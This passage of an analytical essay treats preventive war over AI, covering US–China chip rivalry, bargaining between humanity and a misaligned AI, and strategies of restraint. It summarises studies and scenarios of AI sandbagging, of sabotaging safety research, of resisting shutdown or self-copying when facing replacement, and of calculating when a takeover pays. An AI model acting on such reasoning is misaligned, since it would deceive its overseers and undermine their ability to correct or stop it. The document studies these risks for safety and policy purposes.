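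This advantage could become a closing window. TSMC and others are building chip factories in the United States, so a halt to chip production in Taiwan should hurt American AI less in future. A Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI by stopping that production would therefore have a reason to act soon.

AI competition would be a poor reason for China to invade Taiwan. The United States already has far more advanced chips installed than China, and would keep using them after Taiwan's factories stopped production. China couldn't count on capturing the factories intact, and they wouldn't run for long without foreign machines, parts and engineers. An invasion could also fail or lead to nuclear war, and the loss of trade would do far more damage to China than a few months' delay in AI.

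There is little sign that Chinese leaders are thinking this way, although Mazarr relied on accounts of their views from before the November rule. When the rule came out, Trump was leaving for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year.

If a war over Taiwan began for other reasons, however, AI could make it harder to contain. Delaney notes that attacks on AI infrastructure on American soil would seem less far-fetched once the United States and China were fighting. With chip production stopped, each data centre would be much harder to replace, so an attack that would gain only a few months in peacetime might gain years.

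## When the feared rival is a misaligned AI system

A government might want to destroy a rival's data centres because it fears the AI inside them more than the country that owns them. If that AI is misaligned and becoming more capable, the AI itself is a rising power, and humanity is declining relative to it. The theory of preventive war doesn't depend on armies or borders, so much of it still applies, but some of the conditions that keep wars between humans rare may be missing.

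### Bargaining with an AI

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, applies Fearon's bargaining model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, goals that conflict with people's, and the ability to plan around what others will do. He focuses on roughly equal power because a much weaker AI couldn't fight and a much stronger one wouldn't need to bargain. A war between near equals would badly harm both sides, so some peaceful division should be better for both. Goldstein thinks there is a significant chance that the two sides would fail to reach one.

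An AI that is gaining power creates the same commitment problem as a rival state that is gaining power, because it would have less reason to keep its promises once it was stronger. Goldstein expects AI to become more powerful because more data and computing power reliably improve it, new abilities sometimes appear suddenly, and AI can help build better AI. The sudden jumps worry him most because they leave no time to adjust a bargain gradually.

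Even the obvious compromises would shift power between people and the AI. An AI that accepts an off switch becomes weaker, and people who let an AI improve itself become weaker relative to it. As with ceding the Golan Heights, whoever concedes now is less able to resist the next demand.

Unlike Germany in 1914, people can decide whether the rival they fear keeps getting stronger. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models a choice between halting AI at its present level and letting it become more capable and less dependent on people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting leaves people with 60 and the AI with 20. Continuing would produce 200 in total, enough to make both much better off, but people expect the stronger AI to leave them only 40. They therefore halt, and both sides lose the gains. A binding promise by the AI to leave people 80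 would prevent this. Mohseni points out that the AI might later outwit whoever enforces the promise, so the best time to arrange one is while people still have leverage.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) is more hopeful about promises. It suggests that even a misaligned superintelligence might commit to limits on what it takes, for example by fixing a tax rate or capping its share, because people produce more when they expect to keep some of what they make. This gives the AI a reason for restraint only while it values human output. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them will leave them at most the fraction of its output that depends on their help. If it could produce 95 per cent as much without them, it would leave them at most 5 per cent of the resources.

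### What each side would not know

Peace also requires the two sides to have similar views about who would win. Goldstein thinks this is unlikely. Nobody has fought such a war before, and no test score translates into a chance of winning one. The two sides might also interpret the same evidence very differently. People who assume that AI will always be a docile tool may put their own chance of victory at 100 per cent and so see no reason to offer anything.

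A capable AI also has a motive to hide what it can do. Mohseni considers a case where people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable. If an AI loses little enough by hiding its ability and is unlikely to be caught, every highly capable AI in the model does so, including a well-aligned one that values continuing its work. Deliberate underperformance therefore doesn't prove that an AI is misaligned.

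Debs and Monteiro argue that a visible build-up need not lead to war. Their argument is harder to apply to a misaligned AI system, because the threat to halt the build-up may itself make it hard to see.

### Missing limits on fighting

If a war started, it might be hard to contain. The strategist Thomas Schelling observed that enemies often limit a war without discussing it, by not crossing conspicuous lines such as a coast or the use of poison gas. Each side can recognise the line and answer in kind if the other crosses it. Goldstein doubts that people and AIs would share many such lines. An AI may have no civilians or cities of its own to protect, and the data centres it runs on may be inside human cities.

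In his illustration, each side gets 0.4 if both fight a limited war and 0.1 if both fight a total one. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these numbers, a side should hold back only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Two human armies may have a history that justifies this much confidence, but people and AIs would have no such history.

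### Goldstein's remedies

Goldstein proposes a remedy for each problem. Better measurement of AI capabilities, research into how AI systems reach their decisions, and war games could help both sides agree about the odds. To slow the power shift, he would cap increases in capability and prevent AI from improving AI. To supply the missing limits, he suggests keeping military and civilian AIs clearly separate, or publishing a "price list" that names the computing cluster people would destroy in retaliation for the destruction of each human city. AIs might also get their own territory, such as Antarctica. He also favours trading with AIs and giving them property rights and a place in democratic institutions.

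The cap seems the most useful of these, because in Powell's model smaller shifts in power are less likely to cause a war. But a country that caps its own AI may lose its lead over a country that doesn't, so rivalry between states makes a cap much harder to adopt.

Giving an AI territory or political rights looks riskier. It would have more to lose from a war, but it would also be more powerful, and Goldstein himself argues that bargains which shift power are hard to sustain.

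### The AI's own closing window

A misaligned AI may be a declining power too. Its developer might retrain it, which could change its goals, or replace it with a better model that has different ones. Either would make its present goals less likely to be achieved.

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* imagines a misaligned model in March 2028 that is too weak to take over and knows it. By December, its developer has deployed a more capable successor, which does take over. If the two models had different goals, the first might have gained nothing from the takeover. Its best chance of shaping the future, though small, came before it was replaced.

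The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that waiting may improve a misaligned AI's odds of taking over, but the AI may be retrained or replaced first. Suppose it has a 5 per cent chance of taking over now and would have a 50 per cent chance in a year. It should wait unless the chance of being retrained or replaced in the meantime is above 90 per cent. AI companies replace their models often, so the chance could be that high. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that a model which expects its developer to replace it within months may go rogue as soon as it has any chance of success.

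An early attempt would at least be easier to defeat, and it would warn people about the danger. They might not draw the right lesson, though, and stopping a weak AI would not show that they could stop a stronger one.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates when an AI would gain by seizing control. The AI gets a reward of 1 for every period in which it keeps running, and values each period at 99 per cent of the one before. If people have a 1 per cent chance of shutting it down in each period, cooperating is worth about 50 to it. Seizing control is worth 99 minus whatever the AI loses in the takeover, so it seizes control if that loss is below about 49.

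The model assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which makes fighting look much too attractive. If a failed attempt instead led to immediate shutdown but had no other downside, the AI would need a 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. If people then raised the chance of shutdown to 10 per cent per period, cooperating would be worth only about 9, and a 9 per cent chance of success would be enough. Raising the chance of shutdown without making a takeover harder could therefore make an AI more willing to attempt one.

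An AI that cared little about the future would have less reason to fight. In Saklakov's model, an AI that values each period half as much as the one before will accept even a 50 per cent risk of shutdown. But *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* warns that building short-sighted AI could backfire, because a powerful AI with no interest in the long term might take resources in especially harmful ways.

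Saklakov concludes that no stable peace is possible if an AI loses nothing by fighting, because people who understand this will shut it down first. Each side then has a reason to act before the other does. Rendall and colleagues note that this could happen even if both sides would prefer to cooperate. The AI's motive is preventive if it acts because it expects to be replaced in a few months, and preemptive if it acts because its operators are about to shut it down.

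A misaligned AI with a closing window could try something other than takeover. A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that an AI with poor odds would do better to trade, seek legal rights or argue openly for its values. Another commenter doubts that AIs will have fixed goals to protect. Redwood Research proposes offering an early misaligned AI a deal. The AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety work and help make its successors safe. In return, a foundation would hold money and spend it on the AI's behalf. The AI might well accept, because its alternatives are bad. The harder problem is convincing it that people, the stronger side, will keep their promise to pay.

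### How today's models respond to shutdown

Current AI systems sometimes resist being stopped, but the evidence that they are protecting their goals is weak. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) summarises several tests. In one, xAI's Grok 4 interfered with its shutdown procedure about 90 per cent of the time. In another, OpenAI's o1 had a strong goal and found messages saying it would soon be replaced. It tried to copy itself and interfere with its replacement in about 2 per cent of runs. Researchers designed these situations, so we can infer little from the rates about everyday use.

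*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a setting closer to ordinary work. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of coding tasks and gave each model a way to check whether the request was genuine. In 63,000 trials with seven models, 0.8 per cent of responses didn't comply on one set of tasks, 1.4 per cent on another and 3.6 per cent on the third. Some models carried on even after confirming that the request was real.

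When the models gave a reason, it was usually that the request looked suspicious or that they wanted to finish the task. Caution about fake requests is sensible. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 out of 32 unauthorised stop orders that the researchers hid in files it read. The stated reasons may not be the real ones, but the models' behaviour can be explained without assuming that they were thinking about their own future. The idea that a misaligned AI would face a closing window is a prediction about more capable systems with lasting goals.

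### The argument for striking a follower's AI

Suppose a leading project has an AI it trusts, and a less careful follower is a few months behind. Some people in AI safety have argued that the leader should use its AI to stop every other project, by force if necessary. They call this a "pivotal act". *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* predicts that whoever first controls AGI will probably attempt one, even at great risk, before self-improving AIs spread to many owners.

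That post is mainly afraid of owners who would order an obedient AI to attack. For a follower whose AI obeys nobody, the argument needs four premises:

1. The follower's system will probably be misaligned.
2. Nobody could contain it once it was running.
3. An attack would stop the follower from building it.
4. Nothing cheaper would.

There is good reason to worry that an advanced AI system could be misaligned. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that there is no widely agreed solution to aligning or controlling advanced AI. Rendall and colleagues write that unsafe AGI is faster and easier to develop than safe AGI, which would tempt whoever is behind to cut corners.

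An American official might also cite Biyani and colleagues' results. The three Chinese models had the highest overall rates of non-compliance, with Alibaba's Qwen reaching 11.7 per cent on one set of tasks. None of the four American models exceeded 1.1 per cent on any set. But when the researchers removed the means of checking requests, Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0 to 23 per cent on the tasks where Qwen had done worst, compared with 6.7 per cent for the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Failing to stop a coding task is also very different from trying to seize power.

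The larger difficulty is that the evidence applies to the leader too. If alignment is so hard that a competent follower will probably fail at it, the leader needs an unusually good reason to believe that it has succeeded itself. If the leader has such a reason, such as a reliable new method, the follower could use that method too.

**Containment.** In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) argues that good AIs would often fail to stop bad ones, because attack may be easier than defence and people may not trust the good AIs enough to let them act as needed. Mohseni also finds that one well-aligned AI is not enough. An AI that leaves resources for people grows more slowly than one that keeps everything, so misaligned AIs spread unless they face a large enough expected penalty.

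Suppose aligned AIs leave 10 per cent of their resources to people, and a misaligned AI that gets caught loses 40 per cent of its resources. If monitors catch one in five misaligned AIs, the expected penalty is 8 per cent, which is less than aligned AIs give up, so the misaligned AIs spread. If monitors catch half, the expected penalty is 20 per cent and the misaligned AIs die out. The second premise therefore depends partly on how good the monitoring is, which a leader with the best AI could try to improve. A leader strong enough to disable every rival project may also be able to police what those projects build.

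**Whether an attack would work.** Here too, an attack on data centres would probably delay the programme without ending it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* concedes that if AI advances fairly slowly, the leader would have to rely on means such as hacking rival projects and then monitoring the world for new ones. It adds that this could fail or escalate to nuclear war.

A delay still helps if the leader uses it to learn how to make AI safe. But the attack could also make the follower's AI more dangerous. A government that has just lost its main data centres might rebuild in secret, as Iraq did with its nuclear work after Osirak, and skip safety tests to make up the lost time. The attack would then make the first premise more likely to be true.

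**Alternatives to war.** The fourth premise looks the weakest. Rendall and colleagues point out that no state has an interest in its rivals losing control of superintelligence, so a state that learns how to align AI has a reason to share the method. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A follower would also have a reason to adopt a good method, although it might refuse one that slowed it down.

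Planning a pivotal act also does harm before anyone carries it out. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* argues that the reasoning behind such plans is flawed and that the idea harms institutions that adopt it. A company known to be planning to shut down its competitors would give them a reason to hurry and might give their governments a reason to strike first.

### Comparing the risks

Even if all four premises are partly true, an attack has to remove more risk than it adds. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the follower's AI will be misaligned, and a 20 per cent chance that nobody could contain it if it were. The risk of catastrophe is then 10 per cent. An attack with a 40 per cent chance of eliminating this danger would cut the risk to 6 per cent.

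If the attack also brings an independent 8 per cent risk of a catastrophic war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.94 × 0.92, or about 86.5 per cent. The total risk is therefore about 13.5 per cent, and the attack makes things worse. If the risk of war is only 2 per cent, the total falls to about 8 per cent. Attacking and not attacking are equally dangerous when the risk of war is about 4.3 per cent.

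| The leader's choice | Risk from the follower's AI | Risk of catastrophic war | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Attack, with a high risk of war | 6% | 8% | 13.5% |
| Attack, with a low risk of war | 6% | 2% | 7.9% |
| Share safety methods | 7% | 0% | 7% |

The last row gives the result if sharing safety methods would cut the risk from the follower's AI to 7 per cent. Sharing then does better than either attack, although it removes less of the danger from AI. The leader could both share its methods and attack, but it would gain less from the attack. If the attack still had a 40 per cent chance of removing the remaining danger, it would be worthwhile only if the risk of war were below about 2.9 per cent.

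The argument so far treats the two catastrophes as equally bad. Someone who expects a misaligned superintelligence to kill everyone may consider a nuclear war much less bad, because many people would probably survive it. If the war counted as half as bad, even the attack with an 8 per cent risk of war would be very slightly better than doing nothing. This may be why the argument appeals most to people who think human extinction is at stake. Their conclusion also depends heavily on their estimates of the danger, which nobody can check before deciding.

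### When the leader cannot trust its own AI

A government in a rivalry with another state can usually assume that its own weapons will serve its aims, but a country that leads in AI can't be sure that its most capable system will. If that system is misaligned, the lead may belong to it rather than to the country that built it.

Testing might not settle whether an AI system is misaligned. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. The model in Redwood Research's scenario sabotages safety research where the work is hard to check, so its developer doesn't learn that it is misaligned.

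A leader considering a preventive attack to protect the world from a follower's misaligned AI may have a misaligned AI of its own. The leader would probably use its AI to assess the follower's programme, plan the operation and estimate the risk of war. A misaligned system could exaggerate the danger from the follower or understate the risk of war. It might also gain from the attack, which would weaken the only other AIs capable of opposing it.

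A leader that doubts its own AI should also use its time differently. Suppose the leader's system poses an independent 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, on top of the 10 per cent from the follower's, for a total of 17.2 per cent. The attack with a low risk of war would reduce the total to about 15.2 per cent. If the leader instead spent a few months on safety and cut the risk from its own system to 5 per cent, the total would fall to 14.5 per cent. The leader also knows far more about its own AI than about its rival's, and can switch it off without starting a war.

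Competition makes that harder, because a leader that pauses may worry that the follower won't. But the two states' interests overlap more here than in an ordinary contest for power. China would gain at America's expense if its military became the stronger one, whereas both countries could lose everything if either lost control of a superintelligence. Each therefore has a reason to want the other's safety work to succeed, even while it hopes the other's AI falls behind.

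That common interest helps only if governments believe in the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That would make a preventive attack less likely, but it would also give policymakers little reason to cooperate on safety.

When both governments take the danger seriously, a leader with good evidence that the follower's AI is misaligned may not need to attack. It could show the evidence to the follower, which would have its own reasons to stop. However, the follower might suspect a trick, because the leader would have the most to gain if the follower believed the warning.

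## What could reduce the pressure without an attack

A leader's promise not to abuse superior AI is open to the same suspicion as the leader's warnings about a follower's AI. If the follower could trust the promise, it would have much less reason to attack while it still can.

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do, beyond giving its word, to make such a promise believable. The strategy, which they call restraint, is to show rivals such as China that the United States would not use superior AI to threaten their survival, even if it easily could. A preventive war would be extremely damaging for the United States even if it won, so it might gain by giving up an option that provokes one. The United States showed similar restraint during the Cold War, when it sometimes designed its nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable, even though this somewhat reduced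 its ability to win a nuclear war.

### Paying to be believed

A state can back up a promise by accepting a cost, or by giving up the ability to break the promise. Patell and Guest discuss four kinds of cost, along with what they call foreclosure guarantees:

| Method | What the state gives up | A possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | It pays a penalty only if it breaks the promise | A law making the president consult Congress before using force |
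| Sunk cost | It pays now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI obey published limits |
| Instalment cost | It keeps paying in future, whatever it does | Funding that research for years |
| Reducible cost | It pays now and recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Keeping AI chips in a country that could seize them |
| Foreclosure guarantee | It loses the ability to break the promise | Weapons that switch off over a rival's territory |

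Sunk and instalment costs are the least useful signals of restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 10 in a preventive war, and that an aggressive American government would gain 50 from dominating China while a restrained one would gain nothing. The restrained government would accept a loss of up to 10 to avoid the war, and the aggressive one up to 60, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate China later. Chinese leaders would learn nothing about which kind of government they faced from a sacrifice that both were willing to make.

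A penalty for breaking the promise could work, but in this example it would have to be at least 50, and a public vow is unlikely to carry one that large. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments normally punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in the future, but a dominant state might not need their cooperation.

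A law on the use of force would make an attack somewhat more politically damaging for a president, if Congress wrote it carefully. Patell and Guest point to a 2014 bill that covered combat operations that lasted more than a week and involved members of the armed forces. Autonomous weapons might finish an attack in a day without any soldier taking part, so a law with those terms might not apply. Chinese leaders might also doubt that a president would obey such a law, since the Trump administration maintained that its 2025 air strikes on Iran didn't need congressional approval.

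The United States could put something more concrete at risk by housing many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy them. The chips could stay abroad indefinitely because the United States could still use them. An ordinary deposit would have to be returned eventually, and an aggressive government could wait until then to break its promise.

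The United States might try to take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack on China. To prevent that, the United States would have to strike both countries at once. The host would also need the courage to punish a country that had just shown it could defeat China, and a small state might not have it.

### Guarantees

A weapon that can't work over a rival's territory reassures the rival more than a fine would. Its software only has to check the weapon's location. A weapon that fires only after an enemy attack is much harder to design, because its owner could fake an attack to unlock it and an enemy could hide a real attack to keep it locked.

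A missile with software that prevents it from striking China can't be used to retaliate against China, so the United States would be very unlikely to accept this limit on weapons it needs for deterrence. The limit makes more sense for new kinds of weapon that AI might help to design. Even then, China would have to be confident that nobody could remove the software and that the United States wasn't building unrestricted weapons elsewhere.

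Patell and Guest also suggest limits on the AI itself. A developer can publish a specification of how it wants its models to behave, which could include respect for other countries' sovereignty. This would be useful as a public statement but a poor guarantee, because users can often get models to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone with a copy of a model's files can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests.

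A model with a rule against designing weapons might still help with ordinary science that leads to them, or help build a successor without the rule. The United States could try to make each generation of AI pass the rule on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that this would make AI harder to correct, which would be dangerous if the AI turned out to be misaligned.

### Two obstacles

A cost that seems large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Suppose the United States deposits assets worth 5 per cent of its annual income. If AI makes its economy ten times larger, the deposit falls to 0.5 per cent of income, while the gain from dominating other countries may have grown. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts.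 The growing deposit seems the better idea, because a government tempted by world domination seems very unlikely to hold back to save artefacts.

The other obstacle is that intentions change. Chinese leaders might trust the current president and still worry about the next one, or about what overwhelming power would do to either of them. In Patell and Guest's model, a rival holds off only if the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive is no higher than the harm from a preventive war divided by the harm from domination. If war would do China 20 units of harm and domination would do it 100, China will tolerate a chance of up to 20 per cent. Suppose each new president has a 10 per cent chance of being aggressive. The chance that at least one of the next three is aggressive is about 27 per cent, so China would attack even though it trusted the current one.

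This calculation assumes that the United States is certain to gain a decisive strategic advantage. If Chinese leaders think there is only a 50 per cent chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would gain it if it were, they will hold off from attacking as long as they put the chance that the United States would abuse it below 80 per cent. Reassurance might easily be enough under that uncertainty, even if it would be hopeless were the advantage certain.

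Patell and Guest also conclude that restraint is very hard to prove to a rival that is sure both that the United States will become dominant and that it wants to exploit its dominance. Proving it might require technical breakthroughs as well as a large policy effort. It is more feasible if the rival is unsure about either point. A promise of restraint may also need to last only a few years if the rival expects to catch up.

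A sudden American advance could remove the uncertainty that makes restraint easier, so a promise made early might fail just when China most needed to believe it. Some signals could also reduce that uncertainty. Patell and Guest suggest closer congressional oversight of secret weapons programmes, but acknowledge that rivals might infer from new rules for AI-designed weapons that such weapons are coming. Regular diplomacy would prove little about intentions, because a government can offer reassurance without being sincere, but it would help American officials find out whether their reassurances were working. Without it, they might not learn that China didn't believe their promises until China attacked.

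### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

Restraint reduces the fear that might lead to an attack. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller starts instead from the decision to attack. AI can cause a war only if it gives a government a reason to use force and that government decides force is worth the risks. A state can try to influence its rival's decision by protecting its own AI programme, threatening to retaliate, or offering reassurance and rewards.

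Protection means making an attack less likely to succeed, for instance by hardening or hiding data centres. But it does not reduce the rival's fear, and in Debs and Monteiro's model, hiding a programme can make war more likely.

Threats of retaliation do little to deter an attack that nobody can trace. A missile strike would be easy to trace, but a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or even the assassination of a researcher might not be. Threats to punish a limited attack severely are also hard to make believable. And the prospect of retaliation may not deter a government that expects to lose its independence anyway.

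The leader can try to reassure the follower by making peace more attractive, perhaps through transparency or an agreement to share technology. The follower has to believe that the offer will last, so both obstacles to restraint apply here too. Sharing technology also shrinks the lead, which may alarm people in the leading country.

These approaches can make up for each other's weaknesses. In the first example of the two-period model, attacking was worth 1.7 to the declining state, which could count on only 0.4 of tomorrow's prize if it waited. Suppose the rising state promises to leave it 0.8 instead. The declining state will wait only if it believes the promise has more than a 75 per cent chance of being kept. If protection cuts the declining state's present chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.8, that threshold falls to 25 per cent. A threat that raises the declining state's costs of war from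 0.1 to 0.3 has the same effect.

A promise that wouldn't prevent a war by itself may therefore be enough when an attack also looks difficult or costly.

### Resilient Equilibrium and AGI Rideout

Mazarr combines several of these measures in a strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, which he offers as an alternative to MAIM. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing in its own AI so that it never fell decisively behind. It would prepare all of society for attacks and accidents involving AI, with better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure and plans for operating when important systems fail.

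This last part is central to the strategy because Mazarr expects AI to cause a long series of separate dangers, such as a terrorist using it to make a new pathogen or a model escaping control. Bombing a rival's data centres would not help with most of these. The two governments could start by cooperating against dangers they both fear, such as bioterrorism.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy, by Frelinger and Mueller, also emphasises resilience and is inspired by developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. It aims to deter conflict over AI without disrupting American technological progress, and to keep as many options open as possible for decision-makers in a world with advanced AI.

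| | Resilient Equilibrium | AGI Rideout |
|---|---|---|
| Expected path to advanced AI | Gradual and uneven | Any path |
| Role of promises | Both countries pledge not to attack AI programmes | The main measures don't depend on a pledge |
| What to make resilient | AI infrastructure and society as a whole | Mainly the AI industry |
| Military preparation | Keep the ability to retaliate by many means | Develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces |

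Resilient Equilibrium depends more on a forecast, because a pledge made in calmer times might not hold if AI suddenly began improving very quickly. Mazarr replies that the preparations would still absorb some of the shock, which is plausible if they have been under way for years.

Two of Mazarr's aims also conflict. The United States would learn as much as possible about Chinese AI while hiding and dispersing parts of its own. If China did the same, each country would be hiding what the other was trying to learn. Data centres would be most reassuring if they were hard to destroy but easy to count, which is a reason to rely more on spreading them out and defending them than on hiding them.

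AGI Rideout avoids the problem of trust, since the United States could protect its AI industry and develop countermeasures without any agreement. But Chinese planners may not be able to tell whether a weapon is meant to counter their AI-enabled forces or to attack China. The two strategies are compatible, and it would make sense to start with protection that doesn't depend on trust and add pledges later.

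### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

Restraint requires a likely winner to limit itself. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a bargain that states could make earlier, while the outcome is still unclear. A state with a 20 per cent chance of ending up with everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent share. It would receive the same amount on average, but the first part of an enormous gain could make its people safe, healthy and rich, so the rest would matter less.

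If the value of a share to the state is the square root of its size, a sure 20 per cent is worth about 0.45, while a 20 per cent chance of the whole is worth 0.2. The state would prefer even a sure 5 per cent, worth about 0.22, to the gamble.

The window for this bargain closes as the winner becomes more obvious, because there is less to bargain over. A state with an 80 per cent chance of winning would want at least 64 per cent of the total. Its rival, with a 20 per cent chance, would accept as little as 4 per cent, so they would have plenty of room to agree. But once the leader's chance reached 99 per cent, it would want at least 98 per cent, and the rival would have little to gain from an agreement. American officials who are confident of winning may already see little reason to share, although if their confidence is misplaced, they would have good reason to insure themselves by sharing.

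Some governments would refuse a safe share of power at any stage. Power is partly relative, so a government might think that holding a fifth of it would leave its country at the mercy of whoever held the rest. Another might want to dominate for its own sake. Either government might prefer a small chance of holding all the power to a safe share of it.

The larger problem is enforcing the promise after someone wins. A winner that had promised to keep only 20 per cent of what it held would have to give up the rest, and by then the losers might be unable to force it to. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, with much larger stakes.

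Enforcement would require a way to detect a state that was secretly close to winning. The losers would also have to keep something that the winner couldn't safely take, such as a secure second strike or a large stock of their own chips. It would help if states transferred part of each share before they knew the outcome, for example by holding some of each other's computing power from the start, so that the winner would have less to hand over later. AI systems that reliably followed treaties could help too, but building them would involve the same technical difficulties as the guarantees that Patell and Guest discuss.

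If Fearon is right that nuclear deterrents will survive advanced AI, the losers could resist a winner that tried to take everything. The bargain would then be easier to enforce, but states would need it less.

An unreliable bargain could still be worth signing for a state that keeps up its own AI programme, because it would lose little if the others cheated. Slowing down in the belief that the others would comply would be much riskier.

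### When states would rather stop racing

States might also reduce the pressure by agreeing to slow down or pause. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between normal and accelerated development. In the model, exactly one of them will develop AGI. Accelerating improves a country's chance of being first, but if either country accelerates, both suffer the expected harm from a riskier AGI.

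Suppose being first is worth 100 and being second is worth 20. If only one country accelerates, its chance of being first rises from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 16 to it (20 per cent of the 80-point difference between first and second). If the expected harm is less than 16, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If the harm is greater than 16, neither wants to be the first to accelerate.

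Even then, both countries may end up racing. Once one country accelerates, both face the danger, so the other gains nothing by holding back. Abraham and colleagues therefore think cooperation would need a way for each country to verify what the other is doing.

They also consider a longer race, in which the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Suppose the expected harm is 7, so that a country that accelerates alone still has a net gain of 9 if AGI arrives. If the countries have to stick to one policy throughout and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, holding back is stable only if it earns over 1 more per round than accelerating does before AGI arrives. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn over 9 more. This condition looks difficult to meet, since faster development would normally bring in more money before AGI as well.

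The condition for both countries to hold back is easier to meet if each can respond to the other's choices. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, it can be enough that both do better by holding back than by racing, because a country that breaks the agreement loses this benefit for good. The threat of a renewed race does little to deter cheating if AGI may arrive before either country can carry out the threat.

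Repeated play looks less promising in a later RAND model, where it makes competition worse. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a game in which the United States and China would achieve the most economic growth by cooperating, but sabotage each other instead. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a preemptive strike also makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of AGI to others.

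Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a moratorium on superintelligence to be in each state's own interest. In their model, two states choose once, at the same time, whether to race or pause. A state that wins by racing has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both, while one that wins after pausing causes none. They base the 15 per cent on surveys of AI researchers, though nobody knows the true figure.

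The answer depends on how bad the catastrophe is compared with losing the race. On their scale, winning is worth 1 and losing to a hostile rival is worth 0. A score of 2 for the catastrophe means that it is worse than losing by twice as much as winning is better. Their formulas give these results when the winner takes everything and a small advantage in capability matters a lot:

| Severity of the catastrophe | Equal rivals | One state clearly ahead |
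|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
| 2 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| 5 | Both race or both pause, depending on trust | Both pause |
| 10 | Both pause | Both pause |

In the last column, the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both states make the same choice. Pausing makes sense for the leader at a fairly low level of danger, but the follower sees the pause as its chance to overtake. A government would be near the bottom of the table if it regards human extinction as far worse than losing to a rival, and near the top if it regards foreign domination as almost as bad as extinction.

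Roussel and colleagues think governments are moving towards the bottom. They point to a 2025 poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, and to the 28 countries that expressed concern at Bletchley Park in 2023 about catastrophic risks. This shows the worry has spread, but it is much easier for a government to express concern than to give up a lead.

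In the model, restraint could also make a pause easier to agree on. If the loser of the race could expect to keep 30 per cent of what the winner gets, equal rivals could agree to pause once the severity reached about 0.8, compared with about 1.6 if the winner took everything. A believable promise to share the gains would therefore reduce each state's reason to race as well as its reason to attack.

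But "pausing" in this model means developing superintelligence slowly and safely, and one state still wins in the end. States in the model also can't attack each other, though a frightened follower might choose to. A moratorium could remove much of the danger of an accident and still leave the follower afraid of what the winner would do. To remove that fear, the states would have to agree on what happens after the pause.
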